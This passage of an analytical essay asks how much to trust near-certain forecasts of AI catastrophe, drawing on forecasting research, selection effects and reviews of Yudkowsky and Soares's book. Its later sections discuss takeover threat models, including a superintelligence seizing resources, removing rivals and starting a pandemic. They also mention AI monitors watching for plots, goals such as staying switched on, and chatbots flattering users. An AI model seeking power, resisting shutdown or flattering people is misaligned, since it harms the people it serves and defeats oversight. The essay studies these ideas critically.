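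Nobody has measured *c* for forecasts of AI catastrophe, which is the weak point here. The effect of wording in the survey of AI researchers shows that something other than evidence affects people's answers, but not how large each person's errors are. The formula also assumes that we know nothing about a forecaster except the number they gave. Someone who has argued for the same conclusion for twenty years probably isn't reporting a momentary fluctuation. They may still have made a lasting mistake early on, but that is better treated as model uncertainty.

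Psychologists have also argued about whether random error explains overconfidence or merely produces something that looks like it. Harvey (1997) objected that proponents of the random-error explanation were using "overconfidence" for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists had set out to explain. The dispute matters more for understanding the mind than for deciding how far to trust a forecast, since a 99% forecast that is too high because of noise needs the same discount as one that is too high because of bias.

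### How much evidence near-certainty requires

The third reason concerns how far a forecaster has to move from their prior, which is their credence in catastrophe before considering the particular arguments about AI. When they consider new evidence, they get the new odds by multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

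Someone who starts at 5% has odds of 1 to 19. To reach 50% (odds of 1 to 1), they need a Bayes factor of 19. To reach 99% (odds of 99 to 1), they need 19 × 99, or about 1,900. The table gives the Bayes factor for several conclusions and the direction the evidence has to point.

| Final probability of catastrophe | Starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 190,000 in favor | 10,000 in favor |
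| 99% | 1,900 in favor | 99 in favor |
| 50% | 19 in favor | none needed |
| 1% | 5 against | 99 against |
| 0.01% | 530 against | 10,000 against |

If each piece of evidence is three times as likely when catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, three independent pieces are more than enough to raise someone's estimate of catastrophe from 5% to 50%, but raising it from 5% to 99% takes seven. Seven warnings from people who were all persuaded by the same book are much weaker evidence, because they aren't independent.

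A large Bayes factor is not suspicious in itself. Before someone looks at a card from a shuffled deck, the chance that it is the queen of hearts is one in 52. If they glance at it and see the queen of hearts, they become nearly certain, which takes a Bayes factor of tens of thousands. A glance is enough because people so rarely mistake one card for another. Arguments about what human-level AI will do are much less reliable than eyesight, and nobody can look at the outcome directly.

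This unreliability limits how far an argument should move anyone. Suppose that, if AI were going to be safe, there would be a one-in-fifty chance of someone making a case for doom as convincing as the one a reader has just finished. Even if someone were certain to make such a case if AI were going to cause doom, its Bayes factor could not exceed 50, and a reader who started at 5% should stop at about 72%. To reach 99% from the same 5%, the reader would have to think that, if AI were going to be safe, the chance of someone making an equally convincing case for doom would be less than one in 1,900. That is a strong claim, because people have made many persuasive arguments for things that turned out to be false.

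The calculation is a good reason to examine a 99% forecast more closely than a 50% one, but it cannot show that the 99% forecast is wrong, because the evidence might be that strong.

### Extreme compared with what?

The natural forecast for someone with no specific evidence is the base rate, which is 50% for some questions but not for most. Confidence means moving away from that rate. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%, because it takes more evidence to justify.

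By that standard, two readers with different priors can reasonably disagree about which of two forecasts is more extreme. Someone whose prior for AI catastrophe is 5% should regard a forecast of 50% as more extreme than one of 1%, since the first requires a Bayes factor of 19 and the second only about 5. Someone whose prior is 50% should regard the 1% forecast as more extreme.

Some very small probabilities also need no special evidence. In Alexander's example, Bob is one of a billion players in a lottery, so his chance of winning is one in a billion. The lottery may be fixed, but there is no more reason to think it is fixed for Bob than for anyone else, so that possibility doesn't change the estimate. In the formula above, *P*(X | not A) is also one in a billion.

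Both optimists and pessimists about AI can try to claim this exception. An optimist can say that human extinction is one very specific outcome among the many that a new technology might lead to, so a tiny probability is the default. A pessimist can say that a future that goes well for people is the specific outcome, that most things a powerful AI might do would be fatal, and that some disasters are easy to predict even when their details are not. Neither can settle the matter by counting outcomes, because the possible futures of AI, unlike lottery tickets, aren't a known number of equally likely outcomes, and the answer depends on how one divides them up.

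The choice of prior matters less for the most extreme forecasts than for moderate ones. To reach 99.99%, a forecaster needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 190,000 from a prior of 5%, or by about 10,000 from a prior of 50%, and both factors are enormous. Even a prior of 95% requires a factor of more than 500. A forecaster can avoid needing much evidence only by starting very close to the final forecast, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior, and critics can reasonably ask where that prior came from.

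### Averages that are too timid

When researchers average many people's forecasts, the result is often not confident enough, and they can improve it by pushing it toward 0 or 1, which is called extremizing. This well-supported finding seems to conflict with warnings about overconfidence.

Baron and colleagues tested it in a forecasting study of international events with about 2,000 participants. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. They replaced the group's forecast *p* with

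*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ),

which multiplies the log-odds by *a*. With *a* at 2.5, for example, an average of 60% becomes 73%. Looking back at 80 questions with two possible answers, they found that the best value of *a* was between 1.78 and 3.08, depending on whether they used the mean or the median and on how expert the participants considered themselves. For the mean forecast of the less expert group, extremizing cut the Brier score from 0.196 to 0.139, a large improvement. The researchers chose these values after the outcomes were known, however, so a forecaster who had to choose in advance might have gained less.

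Averaged forecasts are too close to 50% for two reasons. When the right probability is near 0 or 1, forecasters have more room to err toward the middle than toward the end, so their errors pull the average toward the middle. People also keep their estimates closer to 50% because they know they lack information, but a group has more information than any one of its members. Suppose ten forecasters start from 50% and each has a separate piece of evidence that justifies 60%. Each piece has a Bayes factor of 1.5, so together they have a factor of about 58, and someone who knew all ten would be justified in saying 98%.

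This does not justify an individual's confidence. It is the average forecast that is too cautious, partly because each person has sensibly allowed for what they don't know. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, note that individual forecasts are usually too extreme, with some exceptions such as American weather forecasters'. Baron and colleagues later found groups whose averages needed to be made less extreme, presumably because the members had been much too confident.

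How far to extremize an average forecast depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Ariely and colleagues compared two cases. In one, 60 Swedish students had judged statements about countries, such as which of two had the larger population. When a single student leaned toward true or false, they were right about 82% of the time. The average of all 60 was right about 95% of the time, so it deserved more confidence than any student. In the other case, participants with the same training estimated whether skeletons were male or female from the same measurements of bone density. Averaging removed the random errors and brought the estimates close to the correct probabilities, but the participants had little additional knowledge to combine, so there was no reason to push the average further.

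People who forecast AI catastrophe are probably somewhere between the students and the skeleton judges. They have different backgrounds and interpret the evidence differently, but many have read the same few books and papers. Some overlap doesn't remove the benefit of averaging, which helped the students a great deal even though their answers were correlated. However, Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information reduces how far one should extremize, and that with enough of it the best forecast can be less extreme than the average.

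Another problem in applying the method to AI is choosing the starting point from which to push a forecast away. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave extremely bad outcomes an average probability of 9%. Doubling that figure's distance from 50% in log-odds turns it into about 1%, while doubling its distance from a prior of 5% turns it into about 16%. The method does not supply the prior, so the same correction can make the researchers' view either much more reassuring or much more alarming. The amount of extremizing is also a choice, and *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* gives that freedom as a reason for skepticism even where the method has worked well. For election questions, researchers can choose the amount by checking it against hundreds of results, but no such results exist for the arrival of human-level AI.

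## Psychological and social causes of excess confidence

Random error would make the most extreme forecasts overshoot even if every forecaster were careful and worked independently. Real forecasters also have common mental habits, friends who share their views, and audiences to please. Psychologists have measured the effects of the mental habits many times, though rarely on questions about AI. There is much less evidence on the social causes.

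### Narrow ranges and missing feedback

Researchers often study overprecision by asking people for ranges that they are 90% sure contain a quantity such as the length of the Nile. Moore and Healy report that such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. In the experiment reported in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, the ranges contained the right answer only about 30% to 35% of the time. Some participants made a second estimate after considering the opposite of their first view, but their ranges contained the right answer hardly any more often.

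A plausible cause of overconfidence is that people start from a best guess and widen the range only until the numbers begin to look strange, leaving out whatever they haven't thought of. This would affect pessimists and optimists about AI alike. Someone who can picture several futures with human-level AI, all of them fatal, would put nearly all their probability on catastrophe, while someone who pictures only better versions of today's software would put almost none on it.

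Professional forecasters are overconfident too. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968. On average, the forecasters were 53% confident but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

Feedback ought to make forecasters better calibrated. Weather forecasters and professional bridge players are among the best-calibrated professionals. Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), credit both groups' habit of making explicit predictions and revising them when clear results arrive soon afterwards. People who forecast the consequences of human-level AI get no such feedback, and may see only one result.

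But the economists in the Irish Times report got regular feedback and were still much too confident. *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* likewise notes that people who are often wrong should become less sure of their next forecast, but that they seem to adjust too little.

Overconfidence appears to depend on how far ahead people are forecasting. In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Marco Del Negro of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used the same long-running survey of economic forecasters to compare their squared errors with their stated uncertainty. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times as large as the stated uncertainty implied, so a typical error was about 1.4 to 2 times as large as the forecasters should have expected. For forecasts less than a year ahead, they were slightly too cautious.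 The estimates for the longer forecasts are imprecise, and for inflation they are compatible with no overconfidence.

Del Negro's suggested explanation is that forecasters rely more on their own models of the economy when they look further ahead, and that these models differ. If so, the problem should be worse for AI, where forecasts often cover decades and people's models differ even more. But this extrapolates from forecasts of economic growth over one or two years.

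### Scenarios that feel likelier than they are

Adding a detail to a scenario can make it more convincing but can never make it more probable. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, two psychologists asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended, both in that year. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. The average answer was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion.

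The invasion supplies a reason for the break. People seem to judge how likely the break would be after an invasion, and then fail to lower that estimate enough to account for the chance that there is no invasion. The AI researchers who gave a higher median probability when asked about extinction caused by loss of control than when asked about extinction in general may have made the same mistake.

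Something similar happens when a forecaster divides one question into many. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. He then asked them for the probabilities of detailed scenarios that combined election results, the referendum, economic downturns and the level of acrimony. Their probabilities for the basic question added up to 100%, as they should. According to Jason Collins's review of Tetlock's book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, those for the detailed scenarios added up to 158% on average.

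A forecaster can become too confident by imagining one side of a question in more detail than the other. Someone who has worked through ten ways for AI to kill everyone, but thinks of survival as a single vague possibility, will probably overrate catastrophe. An optimist with a detailed picture of cured diseases and cheap energy can make the opposite mistake. Imagining both sides in detail doesn't fully solve the problem. Tetlock's participants finally adjusted their probabilities to add up to 100%, but the most open-minded of them were still less accurate than when they had answered the simple question.

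### Experts with one big idea

These results come from Tetlock's twenty-year study of expert forecasting, the best-known work on which kinds of experts are overconfident. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reports that by 2003 the study had 284 experts, including political scientists, economists, journalists and intelligence analysts, and more than 82,000 predictions. Gardner and Tetlock count about 28,000 predictions. The counts probably differ because each question had three possible answers and each answer got its own probability.

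In a typical question, Tetlock asked experts whether a country's growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Experts gave their probabilities by dividing ten points among the three answers. Tetlock could then compare these probabilities with the results, and compare the experts with simple rules such as giving each answer a probability of one third.

The experts did only slightly better than that rule, slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same, and much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*) that when the experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time.

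Tetlock found that experts' accuracy depended on their style of thinking, and little on their years of experience or political views. He called experts who applied one big idea to every subject "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas and sources "foxes". Hedgehogs were much more likely to call an outcome certain or impossible. As a group, they were less accurate than if they had given each of the three possible outcomes a probability of one third. Foxes did better than that, and sometimes beat the rule that predicted more of the same.

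One reason is that hedgehogs changed their minds too little. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory, and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening if the theory is right and an 80% chance if it is wrong. If the event happens, the expert's confidence should fall to 50%. Collins reports that, after surprises like this, foxes moved about 59% as far as they should have, and hedgehogs only 19%. In this example, a typical fox would end up at about 62% and a typical hedgehog at about 74%. In some exercises, hedgehogs even moved the wrong way.

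Both groups also tended to calculate their probabilities as if their own view of the world were certainly correct, which leaves out model uncertainty. Many experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had. People who misremember their forecasts in this way learn less from their mistakes.

When Tetlock showed hedgehogs their results, some said they had almost been right, or that it was better to err on the side of safety. Others said the questions covered too short a period, and that the long-run trends would prove them right. Someone who is nearly certain about the long-run effects of AI could make the same defense. But the hedgehogs believed in very different trends, so at most a few of them could be right.

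Tetlock thinks there are hedgehogs in every ideology, and mentions both environmental "doomsters" and "boomsters". In the AI debate, a hedgehog could be someone who derives doom from the claim that any sufficiently capable system will seek power, or someone who derives safety from the claim that AI is just another tool. A fox can also reach either conclusion, so a forecaster's conclusion doesn't show whether they are a hedgehog or a fox.

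Hedgehogs seem to err in different directions. Their average forecast was more accurate than about 95% of individual hedgehogs, and about as accurate as the foxes' average. The foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes, who gained less from averaging because each had already weighed several views. Hedgehogs can therefore contribute useful information to a group even when nobody should adopt any one hedgehog's probability.

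There are reasons to be careful in applying Tetlock's study to AI. The economist Bryan Caplan objects that it asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers, which made the experts look worse than they were. His criticism of the comparison between experts and simple rules is fair, but it matters less for the comparison between hedgehogs and foxes, who faced the same kinds of questions. The experts also had little at stake in the survey, and many of their answers were probably quick guesses.

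In Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson discusses another defense of hedgehogs, that they do well at conditional forecasts, such as how much an economy would grow if the government spent heavily to stimulate it. This defense could apply to forecasts of what human-level AI would bring, because they are conditional on its arrival. Hanson replies that hedgehogs have long claimed their forecasts add value, and that Tetlock brought hard data to the question. Economists can also check a theory of stimulus against many past cases, but there are no past cases of human-level AI to check a theory against.

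### How an argument selects its audience

A group can also become too confident because of who stays in it. The economist Philip Trammell described how this can happen without anyone being dishonest or unusually biased.

Suppose people hear the case for an uncommon claim in rounds. After each round, those who find the arguments convincing enough stay to hear more, and the others leave. How convincing an argument seems depends partly on how good it is and partly on chance. The table follows 1,000 listeners through five rounds, assuming each round persuades 80% of the people who hear it.

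| Round | Hear the arguments | Persuaded | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| 3 | 640 | 512 | 128 |
| 4 | 512 | 410 | 102 |
| 5 | 410 | 328 | 82 |

If all 1,000 people had been made to hear all five rounds of arguments, and each needed to find every round convincing, only 328 of them, or 33%, would have believed the claim. But of the 410 people who know the deepest arguments, 328, or 80%, believe it, so it looks as if most people who study the question carefully come to agree.

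The believers also get a misleading impression of their critics. The 672 people who left did so at five different points, and at each point most of those who heard the arguments found them convincing. Each skeptic a believer meets therefore has an objection that seems wrong to almost everyone who knows the reply. Believers will also notice that critics who left early don't understand the later arguments, which those critics never heard.

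This happens whether the claim is true or false. Suppose a better case persuades 90% of listeners in each round. Of 1,000 people, 590 get through all five rounds, and 90% of those who hear the last round are believers. An outsider who polls the best-informed people will find 80% support for the weaker case and 90% for the stronger one, a small difference. The number of people who left, 672 for the weaker case and 410 for the stronger, is better evidence of how good the arguments are, but usually nobody counts them.

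A weak first argument can protect later ones from criticism, because fewer people get far enough to know the later arguments well and point out their flaws. Suppose 1,000 people hear the first of a series of arguments, and only those persuaded by each one go on to the next. If the first persuades only 20% of its listeners and each later one persuades 80%, about 20 people reject the fifth argument, compared with about 82 if the first had also persuaded 80%.

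The model simplifies a lot. People sometimes keep studying a claim they reject, and those who accept four arguments may be especially inclined to accept a fifth. Some also join a group for its company rather than its arguments. But the basic effect only requires that unconvinced people tend to stop listening.

### Selection in the debate about AI risk

In 2023, the forecaster Nuño Sempere applied the model to forecasts of AI catastrophe in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. He estimated the probability of catastrophe at about 10%, and thought that probabilities of 70% or 80% and above within our lifetimes were probably wrong. He saw a small, intelligent community that had spent years producing arguments for AI risk, and no community that had put the same effort into arguments against it.

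Members of Samotsvety, Sempere's forecasting group, compared the debate over AI catastrophe to Christian apologetics. Many people defend Christian doctrine full time and few work full time on refuting it, so someone who looks up the arguments will usually find that the defenders have an answer to everything. Likewise, a neuroscientist who thinks the case for AI catastrophe is nonsense will probably work on something else rather than spend years criticizing it, so the best case for skepticism might never get written.

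A counterexample in the same discussion is that supporters of evolution once compiled extensive replies to creationists, and they were right. A one-sided supply of arguments therefore doesn't show that a view is false, but it does weaken the claim that the view must be true because its supporters seem to win the debates.

Sempere also worried about social pressure. He had noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often came to think AI catastrophe more likely, and he suspected that leaders there treated high estimates as a mark of rationality. Citing a rationality camp he had been involved with, he argued that taking people away from their normal surroundings makes them more open to new ideas, true or not. These are one person's impressions, and people who move to the Bay Area may meet better arguments there. Sempere also said he was mostly reacting to a worldview from 2016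 to 2019 that perhaps nobody still held.

A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that every widespread claim faces some selection. People presumably say twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, which are easier to say, but anyone can still judge whether a twelve-syllable sentence is true. After decades of public argument about AI, he thought, selection usually means that a reader needs a few more minutes to find the opposing arguments, not that the reader must remain uncertain however strong the arguments look.

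He added that we would also expect to see many arguments for AI risk if the arguments were good. Selection may work in the other direction within machine learning, a much larger field than AI safety. People in machine learning have money and reputations invested in their work, and many readers treat them as the natural experts.

The reply is right that the existence of selection alone shows little. As the table shows, a good case and a mediocre one can leave behind similar groups of believers. The strength of the selection matters, but neither Sempere nor his critic measured it. A search for counterarguments also can't find the ones nobody has developed, which was the more worrying part of Sempere's argument. This gap in the counterarguments has probably narrowed since 2023, as critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor have worked out their own view of AI at length.

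Trammell's filter should mainly affect unusual views that take a long time to explain. In most of the world, that means near-certainty of doom. Among people who build AI, it may also mean the belief that AI will soon bring lasting abundance, which has its own long arguments and enthusiasts. Ordinary doubt about AI catastrophe doesn't require five rounds of argument, so the filter gives less reason to discount it. But skeptics who have never looked at the arguments can't base their confidence on having found flaws in them.

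### What experts who know less believe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. The survey asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, and whether they agreed with statements about risk. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with AI safety.

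One of the four ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Another was scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew this idea fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

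Field leans toward the view that many experts dismiss the risk because they haven't encountered the arguments for it. If so, learning those arguments would make them worry more, and the overconfidence would be among the optimists.

Trammell's filter suggests that concern leads to familiarity with the arguments, rather than the other way around. Experts who find the first arguments unconvincing stop reading and never learn the vocabulary, while those who are already worried continue. The survey would then look the same even if the later arguments were poor.

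Field's survey included a small experiment that might have helped to separate the two interpretations. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, warned about powerful technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the result doesn't establish that the texts had any effect. This is weak evidence against the idea that skeptics only need to hear the arguments. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

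*Why They Disagree* (2025) cites a more demanding test, in which small groups of experts with opposing views on AI risk worked together for months. Their views converged little. If they had disagreed mainly because they didn't know each other's arguments, their views should have moved closer. But the organizers chose people because they disagreed, and such people may be harder to persuade than a typical researcher.

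The correlation in Field's survey is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, and so accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Around ten of the respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship program that also funded the survey. They knew the vocabulary and strongly disagreed that the risks were overstated, so they could account for much of the correlation. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. In the much larger survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of an extremely bad outcome as the whole sample.

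The most concerned respondents in Field's survey were slightly less familiar with machine learning. A skeptic could argue from this that ignorance of how AI works causes alarm. That argument is about as well justified as a pessimist's claim that ignorance of AI safety causes complacency.

### Contests that reward exaggeration

Forecasters may also state more extreme probabilities than they believe. Under a proper scoring rule, they get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, but many want to outscore their rivals. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that forecasters with this goal should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 1.

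In a simple example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance of happening, and her only rival says 90%. If she honestly says 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95%, she wins if it happens, so by her own estimate her chance of winning rises to 80%.

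The exaggeration raises her expected Brier penalty only slightly, from 0.16 to about 0.18. If her rival expects her to exaggerate, he has a reason to go above 95% himself, and the two may push each other's forecasts close to certainty although neither is that confident.

The pressure to give extreme forecasts can be stronger when a contest has more forecasters. On a single question, the best score always goes to whoever gave the highest or lowest probability, depending on what happens, so even a sensible forecast in between can't win.

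People do respond to such incentives. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament. He modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Forecasters who do this can look overconfident even if their private beliefs are well calibrated.

Organizers of forecasting contests can remove the incentive to misreport by no longer guaranteeing that the best score wins. Witkowski and colleagues designed a contest that picks the winner by lottery, in which better forecasts have a better chance of winning. They proved that honesty can always be the best strategy only if the contest involves chance.

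In a contest to forecast AI catastrophe, which way forecasters exaggerate depends on which outcome they think more likely. Someone who believes the chance is 10%, and whose rival says 5%, can expect to win only 10% of the time by saying 10%, but 90% of the time by saying 4%. A contest would therefore push most AI researchers, who think survival more likely than not, to overstate the chance of survival, and push people who expect doom to overstate the chance of catastrophe, at least if someone would survive to judge the result.

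If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts or collect a prize. A contestant who cares only about the prize therefore has an incentive to report a probability of extinction as close to zero as possible, whatever they believe. Even a proper scoring rule, which normally rewards honest forecasts, doesn't do so here, because the forecaster never receives the penalty for wrongly predicting survival. Very low probabilities of extinction from forecasting contests should therefore be treated with care, although many participants surely answer honestly anyway.

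### Attention, money and reputation

Most famous forecasts of AI outcomes come from interviews and essays, where forecasters gain attention but aren't scored for accuracy. Tetlock argues that an expert who wants to be on television should claim to know more than they do. In his example, a producer will pick a guest who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia over one who explains why the situation will probably stay much as it is. He says the confident pundits the media prefer are, on average, worse forecasters than more cautious ones.

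That evidence is about political commentary, but it is reasonable to expect the same preference in coverage of AI, where an estimate of 99.99% or 0% makes a better headline than the median researcher's 5%. This would favor extreme estimates at both ends of the range, and it can happen without changing anyone's mind, because journalists call people who already hold striking views. Forecasters can also get attention for years after a single famous success, although one correct forecast is weak evidence of skill.

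Claims about money are more speculative. A charity that works to prevent AI catastrophe can raise more from donors who think catastrophe likely, so its staff have a reason to give high estimates. Sempere pointed out that MIRI pays people to communicate its views, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" pays anyone to dispute them. The MIRI staff member replied that MIRI started out aiming to build advanced AI as fast as possible and became worried only later. He said that its first large donor, the investor Peter Thiel, stopped supporting it within a few years because he found it too gloomy, and that it had no more money than it would have had if it had been optimistic. He was not a neutral witness, but if his account is accurate, fundraising does not explain well how MIRI's pessimism began, though it could help explain why it lasted.

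Commercial interests are larger, and they can favor either reassurance or warnings. An investor in AI companies gains if voters and legislators think the technology is safe. The head of an AI company has the same interest, but might also gain from warnings that make the product sound powerful or that lead to rules smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Critics can therefore explain Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% by self-interest, but they could have explained an estimate of zero just as easily, so the explanation gives no reason to adjust his estimate.

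Some social rewards probably encourage moderate forecasts. The MIRI staff member thought that academics generally gain from sounding respectable, which discourages them from talking about extinction at all. He thought that by 2023 the safest position in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, was a medium probability of doom, high enough to show concern but lower than MIRI's. If he is right, social pressure can influence moderate forecasts too, and some people who give 10% may privately believe a number much closer to one of the extremes.

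## The case that near-certainty can be justified

Forecasters have many reasons to exaggerate, but a very confident forecast can still be right and well founded. Anyone can be nearly certain that an ice cube will melt in hot tea, even though that particular ice cube has never been in tea.

The best-known argument for such confidence about AI is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task) "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Jakub Kraus, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

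Superintelligence is more than human-level AI, so a forecast about human-level AI also depends on whether and how quickly it would lead to superintelligence. Rob Bensinger expects it to do so very quickly. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he points out that people can barely multiply multi-digit numbers in their heads, while software has no such limit and improves with more computing power. AI also went from losing to the weakest Go professionals to beating the best in about a year. Someone who doubts that AI will improve as quickly at science as it did at Go can accept the book's claim about superintelligence and still be much less worried about human-level AI.

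### An easy call

In their introduction, "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", Yudkowsky and Soares say they think it is hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive, but easy to predict what would happen if someone built it with today's methods.

Chess shows how an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. Someone who plays against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as it does. But they can be almost sure they will lose. Computers have outclassed even grandmasters since the late 1990s, as Lucien Crowder (2018) notes in *Artificial intelligence eats chess computers for lunch*.

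The Elo system, which chess players use to measure strength, puts a number on this. If a player's rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a chess player rated 800 points above their opponent has an expected score of 99%. The formula uses only the difference in ratings, so a forecaster can apply it without predicting any moves.

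In the same way, Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligence would defeat humanity. They tell a story in which an AI called Sable starts a pandemic and takes over the world, but only as an example, so showing that one step is unlikely doesn't refute the forecast. However, chess players trust the formula because it fits the results of a huge number of games. Nobody has any results for superintelligence, so the case depends on arguments that the contest would be equally one-sided.

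The journalist Kelsey Piper finds three such premises in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*:

- A superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to.
- It would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect.
- No existing plan would prevent this.

Piper thinks the book also relies on two premises it hardly defends. One is that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence that answers questions well but has no long-term goals. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

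### Whether a superintelligence could win

Yudkowsky and Soares compare people fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. A superintelligence could think much faster than people, copy itself in minutes and discover weapons nobody has imagined. Piper finds this premise convincing, but prefers to argue for it from her experience as a parent. Young children who plan to trick an adult usually fail because they don't know which clues will give them away, and people trying to trick a superintelligence would be in the same position.

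Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. Companies could guard their AI systems better against theft, laboratories could make it harder to obtain a dangerous virus, and cheaper AI programs could monitor the more capable ones for signs of a plot. The same objection weakens the comparison with chess, where both sides start with the same pieces. A competent amateur can usually beat Stockfish if it starts without its queen, and a new superintelligence would start without an army or any factories.

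Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in *More Was Possible* (2025), doubts that intelligence alone would make up for such disadvantages. The MIRI researcher Max Harms replied to her review in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, and in the discussion under it she writes that the biologists she has asked are very skeptical that anyone could engineer such weapons without many slow experiments. She therefore expects a wide range of AI systems that surpass human experts but can't take over the world, and thinks much depends on how people respond to them.

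Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would learn far more than people do from existing data, and would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Piper replies, more practically, that people wouldn't use the proposed safeguards properly. The United States has struggled to keep its most valuable computer chips from China, and people already run AI-written code on their own computers without checking it.

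This premise deserves high confidence for an AI as far above humans as adults are above small children, but less for the first AI that is slightly better than the best human experts, which might be the one that matters.

### Whether its aims would conflict with human survival

Engineers build a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, not by writing in its goals, and they can't tell from the numbers what it will try to do in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favored people who survived and had children, but produced people who crave ice cream. They expect superintelligent systems to have similarly unexpected goals. Controlling more resources and removing possible rivals helps with nearly any goal, so people would die even if the AI had no malice toward them.

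Kraus points out that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make changes. Collier adds that today's models learn from human writing and that their failures have had understandable causes. Chatbots flatter people, for example, because flattery keeps customers coming back. Hostile behavior like that of Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage, has become very rare.

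Harms replies that current systems look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do serious harm. He also thinks training an AI to win people's approval teaches it to tell them what they want to hear. Bensinger argues that a system trained on human writing can imitate people without resembling them inside, just as a program can predict clouds without being a cloud.

Another objection, in Transformer's *Book Review*, is that humans keep monkeys around even though eliminating them might serve human aims better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz partly answers this in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that people destroy many things they are indifferent to, and even some they like, when those things are in the way. People have driven some species to extinction and protected others, so the comparison is a good reason to worry about living beside a more powerful species,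 but it doesn't make extinction nearly certain.

Piper was unsure about this premise before reading the book and was still unsure afterwards. Developers can't reliably stop chatbots from giving harmful advice to suicidal people, but a chatbot asked for 2 + 2 answers 4 every time. Training can make some behavior dependable, but nobody knows whether it can make concern for human life as dependable as arithmetic.

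Even if an AI's aims did conflict with ours, it might take control and leave people alive. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris raises this possibility in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. The book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would then be false, but a permanent loss of control would still be an existential catastrophe.

### Whether present plans would fail

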